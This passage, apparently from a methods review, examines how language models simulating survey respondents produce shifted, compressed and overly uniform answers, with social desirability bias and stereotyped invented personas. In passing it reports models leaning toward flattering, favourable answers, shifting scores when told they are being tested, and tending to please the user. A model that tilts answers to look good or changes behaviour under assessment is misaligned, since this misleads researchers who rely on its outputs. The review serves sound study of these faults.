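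The model's scores are both shifted and compressed:

model's score = 21 + 0.3 × true score

Reversing this formula recovers all three true scores:

corrected score = (model's score − 21) ÷ 0.3

But a researcher needs real answers from at least two of the groups to find the 21 and the 0.3. Dividing by 0.3 also magnifies random errors. If the model gave group A 25 instead of 24, the corrected score would be 13.3 instead of 10.

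Neither correction fixes the correlations between answers, because shifting or stretching a whole scale leaves them unchanged. If income and satisfaction correlate at .2 among people and .6 among simulated respondents, the simulated correlation will still be .6 after both corrections.

### Answers that follow the profile too closely

Real people with the same profile often answer differently. Suchecki and Florès measured how much of the variation in answers a statistical model could predict from the 31 facts. In this table, the total variance of people's answers is scaled to 1.

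| Source | Predictable from the profile | Not predictable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variation was not far below the human total, so checking only the overall spread would have revealed little wrong. But most of Gemini's variation was between profiles, whereas most of the human variation was between people with the same profile. Asking the model again does not restore the missing variation. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the unpredictable variation among people.

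The simulated answers also predicted individuals' answers poorly. Their correlation with the matched person's own answer was .28 for Gemini and .26 for GPT-5-mini, so they accounted for about 7% or 8% of the variance in people's answers.

This result is compatible with the 64-country study, in which models understated the differences between countries, because the models gave some facts about people too much weight and others too little. Personal values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation among people, but more than half in Gemini and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini. Country accounted for less in the models than among people. No single correction would work, because a researcher would have to shrink some group differences and enlarge others.

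Part of the human variation is random error, such as careless answers. The gap remained even when Suchecki and Florès assumed that half of the human variance was error. The prompt may have contributed to the heavy use of values, because the list of values always came just before the question. The figures are also averages over all 15 questions, most of them about trust, politics and other social attitudes, so the results for life satisfaction alone could differ.

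### Simulated Spanish students on the Eysenck questionnaire

A simulated sample can be too favourable on one scale and too unfavourable on another. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* (2025), Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ages and sexes of 826 imaginary students, chosen to match a published Spanish sample. GPT-4o invented a description of each student and answered a short Eysenck questionnaire in that role. The questionnaire has four scales, each with six yes-or-no questions and a score from 0 to 6.

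The Spanish version scores the lie scale in reverse, so here a low score means that the respondent claims unlikely virtues.

| Scale | Real students, mean (standard deviation) | Simulated students, mean (standard deviation) | Difference in human standard deviations | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.56 (1.83) | 2.21 (2.67) | −1.28 | Less favourable |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 (1.85) | 3.28 (2.33) | +0.41 | Less favourable |
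| Psychoticism | 1.71 (1.20) | 1.04 (1.05) | −0.56 | More favourable |
| Lie scale, reversed | 3.29 (1.61) | 0.61 (0.60) | −1.66 | More favourable |

The simulated students' low lie score therefore reflects more social desirability bias than the real students showed. The results in English, Slovak, Portuguese, Hebrew and Turkish, where a higher score means claiming more virtue, are consistent with this. GPT-4o averaged 4.80 to 5.54 out of 6 with no role to play, while the simulated students averaged 5.83 to 5.96. The exact Spanish figure is doubtful, because the paper's averages for each field of study imply about 1.6 instead of 0.61, but both figures are far below 3.29.

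The simulated students' scores also varied less than real students' on the lie scale and slightly less on psychoticism, but more on extraversion and neuroticism. On extraversion, which is scored from 0 to 6, the simulated students averaged 2.21 with a standard deviation of 2.67. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is 2.89, which occurs when everyone scores either 0 or 6, so most of the simulated students must have been extremely introverted or extremely extraverted.

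The invented descriptions probably explain much of this. Business and management students averaged 4.99 on extraversion, while art and design students averaged 0.69. The art and design students also averaged 5.86 on neuroticism, with hardly any variation. GPT-4o had given students in the same field similar personalities, but the wide overall spread of scores obscured this.

### Relations between answers that disappear or appear from nowhere

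Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, compared 111 Italian university students with two samples of 150 simulated students. All answered a ten-item Big Five questionnaire with two items per trait. For one sample, GPT-4-turbo answered repeatedly as an Italian university student. For the other, each prompt also gave an age, gender, field of study, housing situation and working status, drawn at random from plausible values.

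Both simulated samples were mostly too favourable. They scored higher than the real students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, but lower on conscientiousness. Their ratings also varied too little. The real students' ratings typically had a standard deviation above 1.2 per item, while the simulated students used only a narrow part of the scale for several items. Adding personal details increased the variation, but not to the human level.

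Adding personal details did not help the model reproduce the relations between traits. Carpi and De Vincenzo correlated every pair of traits in each sample and compared the simulated pattern with the human one. The similarity was .37 without details and .08 with them. Five traits make only ten pairs, so the difference between the two figures is not reliable, but neither suggests a close match. Among the real students, for example, more neurotic people tended to be less extraverted. Most such relations were closer to zero in the simulated sample without personal details.

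Models newer than GPT-4-turbo have similar problems. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, against a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about organisational change, work engagement and job performance. The models answered as 100 of these employees, and saw up to 11 facts about each but none of their answers. A simulated employee's ratings within one questionnaire varied less than a real employee's, with an average standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19.

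The researchers combined several measures of similarity, including similarity in the distribution of answers and in the correlations between them, into one score with a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that used no language model scored 0.82 after learning only from the other 163 employees. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

Simulated answers can also produce false discoveries. Seven tests of whether one attitude affected another through a third showed no effect among people. Four of the seven were statistically significant in the simulated data, and a researcher with no human data would have had no reason to doubt those results.

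### Inventing people from their personality scores

A model can also do the reverse and invent a person to fit a set of answers. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed Eysenck questionnaires and asked them to describe the person behind each one, including age, gender, race, religion and politics. The models then answered the questionnaire as these people. The original answers came from students simulated by GPT-4o, so the study can show what the models changed but not how close they came to human answers.

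The new scores were neither consistently more favourable nor more uniform than the original ones. Average neuroticism was 3.08 in the original answers and between 2.42 and 3.49 in the new ones, with a similar spread. The test was fairly easy, because many descriptions paraphrased the questionnaire. The models also kept the slant of the original answers. The original lie score was 5.89 out of 6, and four of the five models reproduced it almost exactly.

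The invented people were much too uniform in other ways, which a researcher who checked only the personality scores would have missed. The smaller of two Llama models made every one of them a white heterosexual man. GPT-4o made 99% of them white, and GPT-3.5 made 91% of them women. No model produced anyone Muslim or Jewish.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the original answers to give the highest possible neuroticism score, 6. The people invented by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the larger Llama model scored between 5.91 and 6.00, but those invented by GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model scored only about 4. These two models therefore made very neurotic people look calmer than their answers implied.

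Maximising psychoticism, which includes aggression and lack of empathy, also raised the share of non-binary people from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no evidence for this link among people and warn that the models may be reproducing a harmful stereotype.

### Rating real people from their words

A model can also rate a person from their writing instead of answering for them. In 2023, Derner and colleagues found a favourable slant in ChatGPT's ratings of Czech letter writers, including on extraversion. Of 168 letters by people who rated themselves low in extraversion, ChatGPT identified the writer as low in extraversion in between 0 and 13, depending on the prompt. The two human readers did so in 57 and 32.

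The slant did not affect every average. ChatGPT rated the writers as more extraverted than they rated themselves under all four prompts, but less open under three of the four.

ChatGPT's average error was often smaller than the human readers'. For agreeableness it was about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.9 and 1.0 for the readers. This is partly because ChatGPT's ratings fell within a narrow range. Most of the writers rated themselves as agreeable, so rating nearly everyone as agreeable rarely produces a large error. But such ratings are useless for finding the few people who are not agreeable. Anyone screening for distress needs to know how many of the distressed people a model identifies, which average error doesn't measure.

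*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper divide between high and low traits. Gemma 3 4B had to infer a Big Five trait from a stated preference, such as liking to try new things. It recognised every high trait, but its accuracy on low traits ranged from 0% to 40%. Overall accuracy was 54.5%, so if each trait was equally common, accuracy on low traits averaged only about 9%.

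Zhao and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias from reward training. Neuroticism doesn't fit that explanation well, because low neuroticism is the desirable end, yet the model recognised it only 40% of the time and high neuroticism every time. A simpler possibility is that the model tended to answer "high" whatever the trait, which resembles acquiescence.

The result of another of their tests fits a social desirability explanation somewhat better. The model was given a user's trait labels instead of their stated preferences and had to choose which of four options the user would prefer. It was right for all users high in openness and for none low in extraversion or agreeableness. But it was right for only 7.5% of users high in neuroticism, so it was not simply favouring high traits.

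The preferences in this study came from a language model rather than real people, and the detailed results are for one small model. When that model labelled the answer options instead of judging a user's preferences, its accuracy rose to about 86%, including 91% for low neuroticism, so it could recognise low levels of a trait in some settings.

### Changing the prompt to reduce social desirability bias

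If models give the answers that look best, better wording might prevent this. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested that idea on 5,441 simulated Americans ("silicon sampling" means surveying simulated respondents). They used ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies on topics such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance.

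For nine of the questions, the researchers decided which end of the answer scale was more socially desirable and measured how much further the simulated answers leaned that way:

desirability gap = simulated score − human score

On questions with unordered options, the score is the share who choose the desirable answer. If 70% of simulated respondents and 50% of people want more spending on health insurance, the gap is +0.20. On ordered scales, the score is the average answer, and the gap is the difference between the two averages divided by the length of the scale. Before any correction, the average gap was +0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and +0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

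They then tried four changes:

- Rewording asked how "this respondent" would answer, and also made the language of four questions more neutral.
- Reverse-coding asked the opposite question, on the six topics where this seemed possible.
- Priming told the model to value logic, objectivity and evidence.
- A preamble said that there were no correct answers and asked for honesty.

Because positive and negative gaps can cancel out, the next table averages their absolute values. Negative changes are improvements. The last row shows an additional test of the third-person wording without the other edits.

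| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap before correction | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Change with rewording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Change with reverse-coding | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Change with priming | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Change with preamble | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |
| Change with third person only | −0.064 | +0.029 | −0.043 |

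Third-person wording worked best, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap in the two models it helped. It was the only change that reduced the gap reliably across questions in both models; the full rewording did so only in the smaller Llama model.

The larger Llama model already chose "favour" on gay marriage less often than people did, and the rewording meant to correct for social desirability bias widened the gap. Such a correction assumes that the bias is there, which a researcher can't know for a given question without human answers.

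Reverse-coding failed partly because some questions have no true opposite. The question on gender roles asked about a man who works while a woman looks after the home. The reversed version had them share both roles, a different arrangement that can draw a different opinion. When this question was reversed, all three models' answers moved much further from people's answers.

The preamble and the priming made GPT-4.1-mini's answers reliably worse. Chapala and colleagues suggest that asking for sincerity may signal that someone is assessing the answers. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it would fit Salecha and colleagues' finding that naming the test shifted GPT-4's scores. The third-person wording could work because it makes the assessment less apparent. It could also change the task from playing a person to predicting a person's answers, or reduce the model's tendency to please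 the user.

On every question with a desirable side, that side was also the more left-leaning one. A smaller gap may therefore mean that a model's answers became less progressive, rather than less biased toward what looks good. None of the questions asked respondents to rate themselves, so it is unknown whether third-person wording would lower an inflated life satisfaction score. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did use self-ratings, and neither an instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap with human data.

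### What a researcher can do

The most useful safeguard is a sample of real people who answer the same questions. It can be small and still be informative about averages. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), two ways of simulating respondents missed the human average by 0.37 and 0.40 standard deviations, averaged over 27 questions from the World Values Survey. For a random sample of n people, the expected miss is roughly:

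average miss = 0.8 × standard deviation ÷ √n

The simulated sample missed by 0.40 standard deviations, so on this rough measure it estimated averages about as well as four randomly chosen people would. Adding more simulated respondents doesn't help, because they all share the model's bias.

A human sample reveals errors only for the questions and groups it includes. In the same study, the error was about 0.60 standard deviations for questions about immigration and 0.33 for questions about morality, so accuracy on one topic doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. A researcher who has collected human answers should also check whether the simulated ones add anything. In the Lithuanian study, a statistical method trained on data from 163 people did as well as the best of 37 language models.

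Reporting the spread and the correlations along with the averages would expose many of the faults described here. It is best to report the spread within groups as well as overall, since the lack of variety among similar people was not visible in Gemini's total variance or the Spanish students' extraversion scores. Reporting these faults does not correct them, and stretching the scores to match the human standard deviation still leaves the wrong people at the extremes, because the simulated answers contain so little information about individuals.

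Calibration means using real answers to estimate how a model's scores are shifted and compressed, and then reversing both. The real answers have to come from the group under study. A correction based on Ethiopia, where most of the models in the 64-country study predicted too much satisfaction, would make the predictions for Mexico worse. Calibration also corrects scores only on questions that people in that group have answered. The researcher has to repeat it when the provider changes the model.

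Researchers can train a model on survey records rather than only adjust its scores afterwards. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites studies in which such training, or basing each simulated person on a long interview, made the answers more accurate. It also cites one in which neither prompting nor training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. A review, *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, accepts simulated answers for early screening of questionnaire items, but not for estimating how common a condition is or setting clinical cutoffs.
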